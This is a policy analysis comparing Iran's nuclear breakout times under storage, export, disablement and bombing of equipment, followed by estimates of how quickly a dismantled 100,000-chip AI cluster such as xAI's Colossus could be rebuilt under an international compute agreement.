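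Sharp built his model for the 2026 talks, after the June 2025 war had badly damaged or destroyed Iran's enrichment plants. Swanson and Sharp write in *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (QOSHE, 2026) that by June 2025 Iran's best centrifuges were roughly six times as efficient as those of 2015. Sharp therefore assumes that each new machine produces 6 SWU a year. He also assumes that Iran installs six cascades a month, a rate he takes from IAEA reports on 2025.

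Starting from the 2015 limits, Iran would then have its 1,000 kilograms in just over three months instead of seven, and Sharp puts the full breakout at four to five months. Even if Iran began with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium at all, he estimates only six to seven months. This was the most that American negotiators could hope for from limits on enrichment and stocks, and by Sharp's reckoning it would delay Iran less than the 2015 deal did, even though that deal left 5,060 machines running. (The United States and Iran did reach an agreement that June. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, complains that it buries their disagreements in imprecise language.)

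Sharp acknowledges that his estimate could be wrong, most importantly because it assumes that Iran already has the centrifuges. Iran may have kept up its 2025 pace by installing machines it had already built, and nobody outside the country knows how many are left, how badly the wars damaged its factories, or whether it has the raw materials to make more. If Iran had to make each centrifuge first, the work would go more slowly. Only one of Sharp's simplifications understates Iran's speed. He assumes that new machines start working only the month after Iran installs them, which makes a noticeable difference at six cascades a month.

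The length of a breakout depends heavily on the supply of machines. If Iran starts from nothing and can install only two advanced cascades a month, it needs eight months to make the 1,000 kilograms, compared with just under five months at six cascades a month. That three-month difference is as large as some estimates of the time that storage added in 2015. It supports Sharp's suggestion that a deal should require Iran to destroy its stocks of centrifuges and let inspectors back into the workshops, because empty halls delay a country very little if it has enough stored machines to fill them.

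### Objections to breakout time as a measure

Both supporters and opponents of the deal have criticized breakout time as a measure of the danger. The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, argues that Iran would be very unlikely to break out for a single bomb, because one untested weapon would not deter anybody and trying to make it would invite the attack it was supposed to prevent. FPRI, on the opposing side, also argues that one bomb would be too few. Iran would have to use one bomb's worth of material in a test and have at least one more ready, and even two might not be enough, since North Korea had two failures in a row.

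Storing the centrifuges would delay Iran less, relative to destroying them, if it wanted several bombs instead of one. Several bombs would take longer to make, which would give Iran time to reinstall and use more of the stored machines. In Sharp's model, the permitted IR-1s would take about thirty months to make enough 3.67 percent uranium for three bombs if Iran had destroyed its other centrifuges. It would take about fifteen months if the stored machines came back at two cascades a month, IR-2ms first, and seven if they had all stayed connected. Storage would therefore provide about a third of the delay that destruction would, compared with just over half for a single bomb on the same assumptions.

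FPRI also doubts that extra months would help much, because the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb the enrichment plants, and negotiators would be unlikely to dissuade a government that had already started racing for a bomb, however long the talks lasted. Its analysis suggests that Iran would make any serious attempt at Fordow anyway, where it could work slowly because the mountain protects the plant. The Arms Control Association objects that a countdown makes military action look necessary before a deadline.

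The best reply is that enriched material changes how other governments behave. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* argues that others start treating a country as a nuclear power once it has enough material for a weapon, well before it tests one. Governments that want to prevent this have to act before the material exists, so it makes sense to measure only the time until then and leave out the months of work on the bomb itself.

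This is convincing about capacity, but no capacity figure can show how likely Iran was to try to break out. That limitation matters for judging how dangerous Iran was in 2016, but much less for comparing storage with destruction, because Iran would have had the same leaders and the same reasons to want or not want a bomb whether its IR-2ms were stored in Hall B or scrapped.

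## Equipment that was exported, disabled or bombed instead of stored

Storing centrifuges was milder than other methods governments have used to take nuclear equipment out of use, which include filling it with concrete, shipping it abroad, disabling it and bombing it. Even after these harsher measures, the owner in some cases resumed operations within months. How quickly a country recovered depended less on the damage to the equipment than on whether it could still make or buy replacements. The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 did by far the most physical damage, but inspectors have not returned to those plants since, so nobody outside Iran knows how much is left.

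### Concrete at Arak and uranium sent to Russia

Two of the 2015 deal's measures went further than storage. One concerned the reactor Iran was building at Arak, which as originally designed could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. In January 2016 Iran removed the reactor's core vessel, a large tank with channels for the fuel, and filled its openings with concrete. IAEA inspectors confirmed this before sanctions relief began.

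Three years later Salehi, Iran's atomic energy chief, told Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought a duplicate set of fuel tubes. He said he had kept quiet about them because the other side would have wanted those filled with concrete too. The only evidence for the claim is his word, and he had a motive to make it, since hard-liners at home accused him of giving up the reactor. Even if the claim is true, Iran would have needed a vessel to put the tubes in.

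The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* says that Iran kept building the reactor to the modified design agreed under the deal, which would produce only a fraction of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The reactor was still years from operating when Israel bombed it on 19 June 2025. The concrete stayed in place for more than nine years, but Iran never tried to undo its effect, so we can't tell how long that would have taken.

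The other measure was the export of enriched uranium. In December 2015 Iran shipped about eleven tonnes of it to Russia in exchange for natural uranium. Iran could not get the shipment back, but it could enrich more uranium with the 5,060 centrifuges it had running. Its stock passed the deal's limit of 202.8 kilograms (the uranium contained in 300 kilograms of gas) in July 2019, less than two months after Iran stopped observing that limit. By November the stock had reached 372.3 kilograms, according to *Iran Adds to Breaches of Nuclear Deal with Enrichment Push* (Murphy, 2019).

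That is an increase of roughly 40 kilograms a month, and at that rate Iran would have needed well over a decade to replace everything it had exported. But by June 2020 it already held enough low-enriched uranium for one bomb, if enriched further. Exporting the stock had therefore given other governments about a year from the first breach, at the pace Iran chose, and they would have had less time if Iran had reinstalled its stored machines first. Advanced centrifuges later sped up enrichment, and the IAEA estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms at 60 percent.

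### Libya and North Korea

Libya gave up its centrifuge programme altogether. In December 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced nuclear weapons after secret talks with the United States and Britain. The following month an American transport aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including centrifuge parts and uranium gas, to Tennessee, and a ship collected much more in March.

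Libya would have needed a new supplier to start again. It had bought its machines from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which was collapsing at the same time. It had never got beyond small test cascades, and although it had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better type, it had not received the rotors, the parts that are hardest to make. Libya never tried to rebuild the programme before rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011. It had far less to lose than Iran, although its case is often cited as a model for Iran. Iran designs and manufactures its own centrifuges, so flying out its equipment would not have the same effect.

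North Korea kept both its equipment and its engineers. In 2007 it agreed to disable three facilities at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site: a small reactor that produced plutonium, a factory that made the reactor's fuel, and a plant that separated plutonium from the spent fuel. American specialists supervised the work and wanted steps that would take about a year to undo. Crews removed equipment and began unloading the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods. In June 2008 North Korea blew up the cooling tower in front of television cameras.

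North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and announced less than two weeks later that it was separating plutonium again. (It had already undone some of the disablement work during a dispute in the autumn of 2008, so the whole job took longer than that.) The reactor stayed off for another four years. In April 2013 North Korea announced that it would restart it, and by late August satellite images showed steam. Engineers cooled the reactor with water pumped from the river instead of rebuilding the tower, so the most spectacular piece of destruction did little to hinder the restart.

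By then North Korea also had a second way to make material for a bomb. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists what it said were about 2,000 centrifuges, in a building of the disabled fuel factory. It said work there had begun in April 2009. Nineteen months is very fast for a first enrichment plant, so North Korea had probably made and tested the machines somewhere else beforehand, in work that disabling the three known plants did not stop.

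### The strikes on Iran's enrichment plants

By the spring of 2025 Iran had 126 cascades installed, 102 of them in the main plant at Natanz and 16 at Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association. On 13 June Israel destroyed the pilot plant at Natanz and the building that supplied electricity to the whole complex. The loss of power may have wrecked underground centrifuges that no bomb had reached, because a fast-spinning rotor can break if it slows down without control. On 22 June the United States dropped twelve of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told his board the next day that the vibrations had probably destroyed the centrifuges there even if the bombs had not penetrated the hall.

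The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, at the start of a longer war. In satellite images from early March, the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant. Later images showed severe damage to the heavy water plant near Arak.

The attackers also hit the supply chain. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* reports that many of the sites that made and assembled centrifuges were damaged, and that Iran's only plant for turning uranium into gas and its only mill for uranium ore were destroyed. Without a new supply of gas, new centrifuges could enrich only what Iran already holds, though that is a great deal.

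American estimates of the setback have varied widely. The Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated it at months, a Pentagon spokesman later said one to two years, and Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said that Iran would need "years" to rebuild the three bombed sites. The Arms Control Association objects that Iran wouldn't have to rebuild all three to get close to a bomb again. This criticism is fair, because an estimate for restoring 126 cascades is little help in predicting how soon Iran could run two or three.

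By November 2025, Iranian officials had said that the damage had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. If that was true and remained so a year later, the strikes had halted enrichment for about seventeen months. In 2019, Iran needed 52 days to bring two cascades back from Hall B. But some of the seventeen months, perhaps most of them, may reflect caution rather than the time needed to rebuild, because Iran had little reason to rebuild in places that its enemies had bombed once and would bomb again.

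### Surviving centrifuges and uranium

The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had about 22,000 centrifuges installed before the strikes, including some 14,700 advanced ones, Iran International reported. The European Council on Foreign Relations says that about 18,000 were operating and that the strikes probably destroyed many of them. It thinks the other 4,000 or so may be salvageable, because centrifuges are less vulnerable to a blast when they aren't spinning.

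That may be optimistic. By the Arms Control Association's count, 19 cascades in the main Natanz plant and three at Fordow were idle, and together they make up nearly all of the 4,000 machines. Most of the idle machines were therefore in underground halls that the institute describes as "extensively damaged". A stationary rotor can survive a shock or a power cut, but it is no better protected than a spinning one against a falling roof, so someone would have to inspect the halls to find out whether the machines survived.

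These figures also leave out the stock of old IR-1s in Hall B, which the IAEA has been unable to verify since 2021, and the centrifuges that Iran made but never installed. The Arms Control Association points out that Iran's known production rate was higher than its installation rate. Grossi said as early as 2023 that the agency did not know where all of them were.

A small number of centrifuges would be enough because the uranium is already enriched to 60 percent. By the standard formula, turning about 44 kilograms of it into one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes only about 56 SWU if the waste still contains 20 percent uranium-235, compared with about 5,700 SWU starting from natural uranium. If each machine does 6 SWU a year, as Sharp assumes for Iran's newer types, a single cascade of 174 could do the job in about three weeks. A makeshift plant would probably be less efficient,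 but the result is consistent with the Arms Control Association's worst case, in which Iran has moved some of the uranium to a small secret site with advanced machines and is only weeks from a bomb's worth.

Most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent is probably still underground. Grossi said in March 2026 that the tunnels at Isfahan held a little over 200 kilograms at the last inspection and that nobody had seen signs of its removal, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). He believed there was more at Natanz and that some of the rest might have been destroyed. Satellite images show a truck taking 18 blue containers into the Isfahan tunnels on 9 June 2025, four days before the first strikes, according to enikos.gr's *ΟΗΕ*, a Greek report of an Associated Press interview with Grossi. He called all this a best estimate because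 inspectors have not been able to check the material or their own seals.

### The lack of inspections

For a few days in June 2026, it seemed the inspectors might return. According to The Indian Express' *US-Iran MoU*, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 and 18 June and gave themselves sixty days to negotiate a final deal. In the version published in i24NEWS's *US releases 14-point US-Iran MoU for the first time*, they agree to settle what happens to the enriched uranium, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as the baseline. Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was until the final deal.

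But the memorandum doesn't define "as it was". Acton asks whether Iran could dig out buried uranium and call it environmental protection, and expects the United States would see this as a violation. The two sides immediately disagreed about inspections. On 23 June, AFP's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that Iran was refusing access to the bombed sites. Grossi insisted the next day that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

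Five months later they had not. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power station, which the strikes had left undamaged. In September the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, who now heads Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, an article in the newsletter Savage Minds, adds that Iran would not negotiate about its programme until the war had formally ended.

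The IAEA also cannot find Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant. Iran told the agency about the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says the plant came under attack, but Jonathan Ruhe, quoted in JINSA's *Where is Iran’s Enriched Uranium Now?*, says the June 2025 strikes missed it and another deep site near Natanz known as Pickaxe. Inspectors would have to visit the plant to determine which account is right.

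Satellites can show digging, traffic and collapsed entrances, but not whether cascades are running in a tunnel, how many centrifuges are in a warehouse or what is inside a blue container. In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security described a fortified site that Iran was building unusually fast inside a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz. The institute thought the site might be for missiles but could not exclude a nuclear purpose, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic article *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع*. Inspectors could settle some of these questions quickly, but not all. The Arms Control Association warns that even with full access it would be hard to distinguish what the bombs destroyed from what Iran had moved.

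Bombing therefore made a restart harder to detect, whereas storage had made it easier. Until 2021 other governments could have learned within a day that Iran was emptying Hall B. Iran's programme is now much weaker, but those governments might not notice if it started again.

### What made reversal slow

| Measure | What the country lost | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete in the Arak core, 2016 | The reactor's core vessel | Iran kept to the new design; Israel bombed the reactor in 2025 |
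| Export of Iran's enriched uranium, 2015 | About eleven tonnes of material | One bomb's worth of low-enriched uranium about a year after the first breach |
| Removal of Libya's equipment, 2004 | Its centrifuges and its foreign supplier | Libya never tried to rebuild |
| Disablement of Yongbyon, 2007–2008 | A cooling tower and some plant equipment | Plutonium separation resumed within weeks; the reactor about five months after an announcement |
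| Strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Most operating centrifuges, probably, and many workshops | No confirmed restart by November 2026, and no inspections |

Losing equipment did not delay a country for long if it could still produce more. Iran replaced its uranium because its centrifuges had never stopped, and North Korea found another way to cool its reactor. Libya depended on foreign suppliers and lost them, but it had also decided to stop, as had South Africa, Brazil and Argentina. The Washington Institute's *What Nuclear Restrictions Would Be Required for a Viable Iran-Israel Ceasefire?* cites those last three as countries that gave up their nuclear programmes because they had come to think them unwise. Dismantlement has not been tested as hard in the countries that decided to stop as it has in Iran.

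Skill is the hardest thing to remove. Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists in June 2025, by the Arms Control Association's count, and the European Council on Foreign Relations expects this to hamper research and the training of successors. But both organizations think Iran has kept the essential knowledge. Iran has been building centrifuges for decades, so many people there must know how to make them.

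The means of production fall somewhere in between, and Iran's record suggests how much they matter. In May 2021 it had fewer than 2,000 advanced centrifuges installed. Four years later it had about 14,700, and only a hundred or so of the added machines could have come from Hall B. Iran must therefore have made nearly 13,000 new machines, or about 260 a month, enough for one and a half cascades. It did this under sanctions and after repeated sabotage. The true rate could be higher, since Iran may have built more machines than it installed.

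If Iran had to start with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium, but with its workshops running at that pace, it would need about nine months by Sharp's method to produce enough 3.67 percent uranium for one bomb. It would need just under five months if it already had the machines and installed six cascades a month. Destroying the stored machines would therefore delay Iran by roughly four months if the workshops survived. If the workshops were gone too, Iran would first have to replace them, and nobody has published a good estimate of how long that would take.

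### Requiring destruction in a new deal

In the Washington Institute's paper, written during the June 2025 war, Richard Nephew, a former US deputy special envoy for Iran, and Patrick Clawson argue that a new agreement should go well beyond storage. They want Iran to give up enrichment permanently and send the dismantled equipment abroad. Iran would also account for every facility that makes centrifuges or their parts, and promptly destroy the production equipment and any stored machines. Inspectors would keep track of the technical staff, and Iran could clean up bombed sites only with inspectors present.

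Another advantage of destruction, apart from the extra months, is that it doesn't depend on Iran's continued cooperation. Inspectors need to see a centrifuge crushed only once, but they had to monitor Hall B as long as it held anything, and Iran ended that monitoring after five years. The 2015 deal probably allowed storage so that Iran would have spares and could use the better machines later. Those reasons would disappear if a new deal banned enrichment, but would partly remain if it let Iran keep a small plant.

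However, Iran can only destroy the centrifuges it declares or inspectors find. The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021, so it has no reliable total to compare with the number destroyed. Iran could hand over 10,000 wrecked machines, keep a few hundred good ones, and appear to have complied fully. Nephew and Clawson concede that even strict verification has limits, and think that continued threats of sanctions or force would probably be necessary.

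The text would also have to specify whether Iran may keep making centrifuge parts, because requiring it to destroy existing centrifuges would achieve little if it were legally building new ones a few months later. In 2003 Iran agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to suspend enrichment but continued to manufacture centrifuge components, which it said the agreement allowed. The Europeans disagreed, and according to Acton, the dispute caused the agreement to collapse in less than a year.

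Diluting Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium to 3.67 percent would raise the enrichment work remaining for each bomb from about 56 SWU to about 1,000, a big improvement. But mixing it with natural uranium would also turn 440.9 kilograms into almost nine tonnes, which is far above the 2015 deal's cap and enough for eight bombs if Iran enriched it again. Diluting the uranium inside Iran, the memorandum's baseline, would therefore give less protection than diluting it and then exporting it.

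Iran would want a lot in return for all this, since it would lose the fallback that its stored centrifuges gave it when the United States left the last agreement. Acton expects Iran to accept precise terms only in exchange for a larger programme than Washington would like. If the negotiators can't get everything destroyed, they should start with the uranium enriched to 60 percent, followed by the advanced centrifuges and the workshops that make them, because the thousands of old IR-1s matter much less.

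## How long a dismantled AI cluster would take to rebuild

A company that removed the racks from a 100,000-chip AI cluster but kept the building, power supply and cooling could probably get it working again in about two months. If it also had to refit the hall, it would need roughly four to seven months. These estimates are based on how quickly companies have built new clusters, because nobody is known to have dismantled one under an agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists dismantling data centres to extend breakout times among its open research questions.

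Most of the evidence comes from Colossus, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. (Musk's SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026.) xAI built Colossus unusually fast, so its timeline shows what a rich owner in a hurry can do rather than how long construction ordinarily takes.

### The steps of assembly

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 139 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to *Colossus 1*, one of several construction timelines that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements. The power comes from the grid through a substation or from gas turbines on the site, and transformers, switchgear and cables distribute it around the hall.

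Almost all of that power turns into heat. At Colossus, pumps circulate liquid through the racks to carry the heat away, and chillers or cooling towers outside release it. Crews have to clean, fill and leak-test this plumbing before they can run the chips at full load.

Then technicians bring in the racks. xAI's servers held eight H100s each, with eight servers to a rack, so 100,000 chips filled about 1,560 racks. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes the rack, with its cooling and network equipment, as the standard block from which xAI assembled the site. The time needed to reinstall them would therefore depend heavily on whether the owner had removed whole racks or taken them apart. Technicians can roll a complete rack into place and reconnect it. If an agreement had also required the owner to take the chips out of the servers, technicians would first have to reassemble 12,500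 servers.

Reconnecting the network is more tedious. Each chip has its own link to a switch, and further layers of switches connect the racks, so a cluster of this size has well over 100,000 connections. Technicians have to plug every cable into the right port, which is simple if they have kept the labels and the wiring plan. Otherwise, they have to trace or redo the wiring.

Finally, engineers install software, run every server at full load to find the faulty ones, and test larger and larger groups of racks together. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results and wait for the slowest, so one faulty chip or cable can delay thousands of others. As a hypothetical example, if 2 percent of the servers developed a fault in storage, technicians would have to repair or replace 250 of them.

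### Company claims and satellite images

The best-known figure for building a large cluster is 122 days. Fortune (2024) quotes Musk's announcement on 2 September 2024 that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online in that time "from start to finish". NVIDIA (2024) repeated the figure in a press release that October, and it also appears in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing. All three statements come from companies that benefit from looking fast, including NVIDIA, which sold xAI the chips and the network.

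Epoch AI's dates broadly support the claim. Its timeline has work starting on 24 April 2024 and 100,000 chips in place on 2 September, 131 days later. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI uses Musk's statements as well as satellite images. In early September, people who knew about the site's power supply and chip orders reportedly said that fewer than half of the chips were running, because power and network equipment were short. The 122 days may therefore be how long xAI took to install the cluster, with full operation coming somewhat later.

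Later claims by Musk's companies are less well supported. xAI said it doubled Colossus to about 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier. Epoch AI gives 17 February 2025 as the date Colossus reached that size, 168 days after it reached 100,000. That is the date of the first public confirmation, so xAI may have finished earlier.

The gap is wider at Colossus 2, a larger site that xAI began nearby in 2025. SpaceX claims it brought the first cluster there online in 91 days but doesn't say when the count began. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, crews were clearing land on 28 February 2025, and the first 110,000 chips were online by 19 October, 233 days later. The satellite images were taken weeks apart, but that is too little uncertainty to explain a difference of 142 days. SpaceX probably counted from a later stage, such as the start of work inside the hall.

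In January 2026 Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. According to 3DTested, Epoch AI found only about 350 megawatts of cooling at the site.

| Project | Company claim | Epoch AI's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | 122 days | 131 days from the first work on the site |
| Colossus 1, next 100,000 chips | About 92 days | At most 168 days |
| Colossus 2, first 110,000 chips | 91 days | At most 233 days from land clearing |
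| Colossus 2, one gigawatt | Reached by 19 January 2026 | Reached between April and June 2026 |

Colossus 2 passed one gigawatt of total power 13 to 15 months after land clearing began. That timing is inferred from Epoch AI's estimates of 490 megawatts of computing equipment in early April and 946 in mid-June, and from its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which puts a site's total power at about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites 12 months as the fastest planned time for a site of that size, and about four months as the fastest completed build of any frontier data centre. The four-month build appears to be Colossus 1.

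### Time for the building and time for the racks

xAI built its first cluster in a disused Electrolux factory, although Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) write in *xAI's Colossus 2* that it was erected "from scratch". To estimate from xAI's build time how long a dismantled cluster would take to rebuild, we have to separate the time xAI spent on the building and its services from the time it spent installing racks.

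NVIDIA's press release says that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. NVIDIA gave no dates, but Data Center Dynamics reported that Musk announced the system had gone live on 22 July 2024. If NVIDIA was counting to that day, the first rack arrived around 3 July. By then xAI had spent 70 days on the building, power and cooling. It took another 61 days to reach 100,000 chips, an average of about 1,600 chips, or 26 racks, a day.

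The 61 days could be too long or too short an estimate for a cluster whose services are intact. When Colossus went live, it had only 8 megawatts of grid power, according to Data Center Dynamics, or about 6 percent of what 100,000 chips would need. xAI was still adding generators while technicians installed the racks, so an owner with power ready in the hall could go faster. But the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 32,000 chips were on the site when Colossus went live, and if many of the chips weren't working in early September, the real time was longer than 61 days.

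xAI later installed racks faster still. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI counts another 110,000 chips by 6 April 2026 and a further 220,000 by 15 June. The last group came within 70 days, or about 44 racks a day, since the newer chips sit 72 to a rack. The true rate may have been lower, because these dates partly reflect when cooling equipment became visible, and xAI could have brought in some of the racks before April.

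These records can be applied to three depths of dismantlement.

| What the owner has done | What it has to do to restart | Until the first racks train | Until 100,000 chips work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched the racks off in place | Restore power and coolant, test, replace failed parts | Days | Perhaps two weeks |
| Removed the racks and kept the services | Bring back racks, recable, test | About three weeks | About two months |
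| Stripped the whole hall | Refit power and cooling, then install the racks | Three to five months | Four to seven months |

The first row is a guess, because nobody seems to have published a restart time for a large cluster that had stood idle. The time would depend on what faults technicians found. The delay would be short compared with any political response, as at Fordow, where Iran restarted complete cascades within days.

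The estimate for a stripped hall combines the pace of Colossus with a more ordinary one. When Epoch AI lacks better evidence, it assumes that a new data centre starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, which it describes as the typical time for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. This rule of thumb assumes that power and cooling are ready by then. A stripped hall resembles a newly roofed building, but its owner would have the old plans and might have the old equipment in storage.

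Removing the cooling alone can take chips out of use. In September 2025, satellite images of Colossus 1 showed that xAI had removed some of the site's chillers and was adding large cooling towers. The chips probably never left the building, but Epoch AI's estimate of the site's working capacity fell by about a quarter and did not recover until 7 November, seven weeks later. The estimate is based on equipment visible outside, so xAI may have kept more chips running than Epoch AI estimated.

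Removing a cluster's cooling and power equipment gives outsiders warning of a rebuild as well as delaying it, because replacing that equipment is easier to see than replacing racks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units, backup generators and substations distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in satellite images. Replacing them would take weeks of outdoor work. Racks can go back in through a loading door, and outsiders would need inspectors or cameras in the hall to notice.

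If the building or its power connection were gone too, rebuilding could take years. SpaceX gives about two years as an industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt data centre on empty land, though this comparison makes its own construction look fast. Epoch AI found that the large sites it tracked would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Even well-funded projects get delayed. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* reported that only about 200 megawatts seemed to be working at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI pushed back its estimated date for 600 megawatts there from 1 April to late May, and for the last two buildings from July to November.

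### A worked example

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips like the H100, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. Suppose a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The cluster then performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second.

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, very large by the standards of 2025, takes 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

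Suppose the owner has removed the racks and brings them back at a steady rate over 60 days. If it starts training on the first racks and adds the others as they arrive, the delay is 30 days under the T/2 rule, and the run finishes on day 175. If it waits until every rack is back, the run finishes on day 205.

Training could realistically start before every rack is installed. Engineers regularly save a model's state during training and can restart from a saved copy on more chips, although they have to redistribute the work each time. They would probably add racks in blocks instead of one by one. If they added four equal blocks, one every 15 days, the delay would be 37.5 days, because the racks in each block would sit idle until the block was complete.

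The timing at Colossus gives a similar result. If nothing runs for the first 19 days and capacity then rises evenly until day 61, the delay is 40 days. If about a third of the chips start together on day 19, as SemiAnalysis's estimate for July 2024 would imply, and the rest start evenly until day 61, the delay is 33 days.

Stripping the hall has a much larger effect. At xAI's pace, the owner loses 70 days before the first rack arrives and about 30 more while the racks come in, so the run finishes about 100 days late. Using Epoch AI's 150 days instead of 70 gives a delay of about 180 days, which is slightly too long because the 150 days already include installing some racks.

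Current chips would finish the run much sooner, but reinstalling them would take about as long. Epoch AI estimates that the 110,000 GB200 chips in the first cluster at Colossus 2 have the capacity of about 278,000 H100s, and they fill about as many racks as the 100,000 H100s did. On the same assumptions, they would complete the run in 52 days. If the racks returned over 60 days, the owner would finish the run in 82 days by using each rack as it returned, or in 112 days by waiting for all of them. The delay is still 30 to 60 days, but governments would have less than three months in total to respond in the faster case, compared with almost six for the older chips.

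The training run could be shorter still, because the figure of 10^15 operations a second is for 16-bit numbers, and these chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use the 8-bit format. If the chips still reached 40 percent of their higher peak, the run would take 73 days on the intact H100 cluster and 26 on the newer one. Technicians would still need the same amount of time to reinstall the racks.

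Future runs will probably be much larger. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that, if trends continued, the largest run two years later could use the computing capacity of about 2.5 million H100s. It did not say how long the run would last, but on the assumptions above, a 100-day run would use about 8.6 × 10^27 FLOP, 17 times as much as in the first example.

In its fastest phase, xAI added about 556,000 H100-equivalents to Colossus 2 in 70 days. At that pace, one site would need 315 days to reinstall 2.5 million. The run would finish before all the racks were back, so the T/2 rule no longer applies. If capacity rises evenly over a period T, the work done by day t equals t²/2T days at full capacity. A job that takes W days on the intact cluster therefore finishes on day

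t = √(2TW),

which here is day 251.

| Cluster and run | Days on the intact cluster | Days to reinstall | Finish if training starts on the first racks | Finish if training waits for all racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145 | 60 | Day 175 | Day 205 |
| 110,000 GB200s, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 52 | 60 | Day 82 | Day 112 |
| 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 8.6 × 10^27 FLOP, one site | 100 | 315 | Day 251 | Day 415 |
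| The same, at five sites at once | 100 | 63 | Day 132 | Day 163 |

The last two rows differ only in how many crews are at work. With five sites working at once, the delay falls from five months to one. A cluster that is 25 times as large doesn't take 25 times as long to reinstall if its owner has enough halls and technicians. Any estimate for a large company or a government should therefore start from how many racks it can install a day across all its sites.

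### What could make it slower

Power is the most likely obstacle. SpaceX tells investors that how fast it can add computing capacity depends on how quickly it gets power and a building equipped to use it. If a halt lasted years, a utility would be unlikely to reserve 139 megawatts for a company that wasn't using it. The owner might have to wait for new grid capacity or bring in generators. At Colossus 2, turbines that were in place but not fully connected on 8 September 2025 looked connected by 19 October, so the last stage of that work took at most six weeks. Getting turbines could take much longer if the owner had none.

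Missing network equipment could delay a rebuild even if every chip were available. NVIDIA claims that its specialised network at Colossus maintained 95 percent data throughput, while standard Ethernet would have reached only 60 percent at that scale. NVIDIA is advertising its own product, but if the figures are even roughly right, an owner that had lost its specialised switches could still train a model on ordinary ones, only more slowly. Storing the switches in another country would therefore delay the owner longer than storing them beside the racks, but it might not stop the training run.

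It is harder to estimate how much the loss of experienced staff would slow rebuilding. Iran kept thousands of centrifuges running throughout the deal, so its crews stayed in practice. Under a halt on large training runs, the engineers who know how to keep 100,000 chips working together would move to other jobs, and some would forget details that nobody had written down. Electricians, plumbers and technicians would keep their skills, since ordinary data centres need them too. The delay would probably come in final testing, where experience matters most.

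Old chips remain useful for longer than one might expect from the industry's pace. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Yet in May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, including H100s that xAI had installed almost two years earlier. Chips stored in a warehouse for five years might suffer from corroded connectors or leaking coolant, and spare parts could become scarce. How many would fail is unknown, but the owner could reduce failures by draining the cooling loops and storing the racks in dry air.

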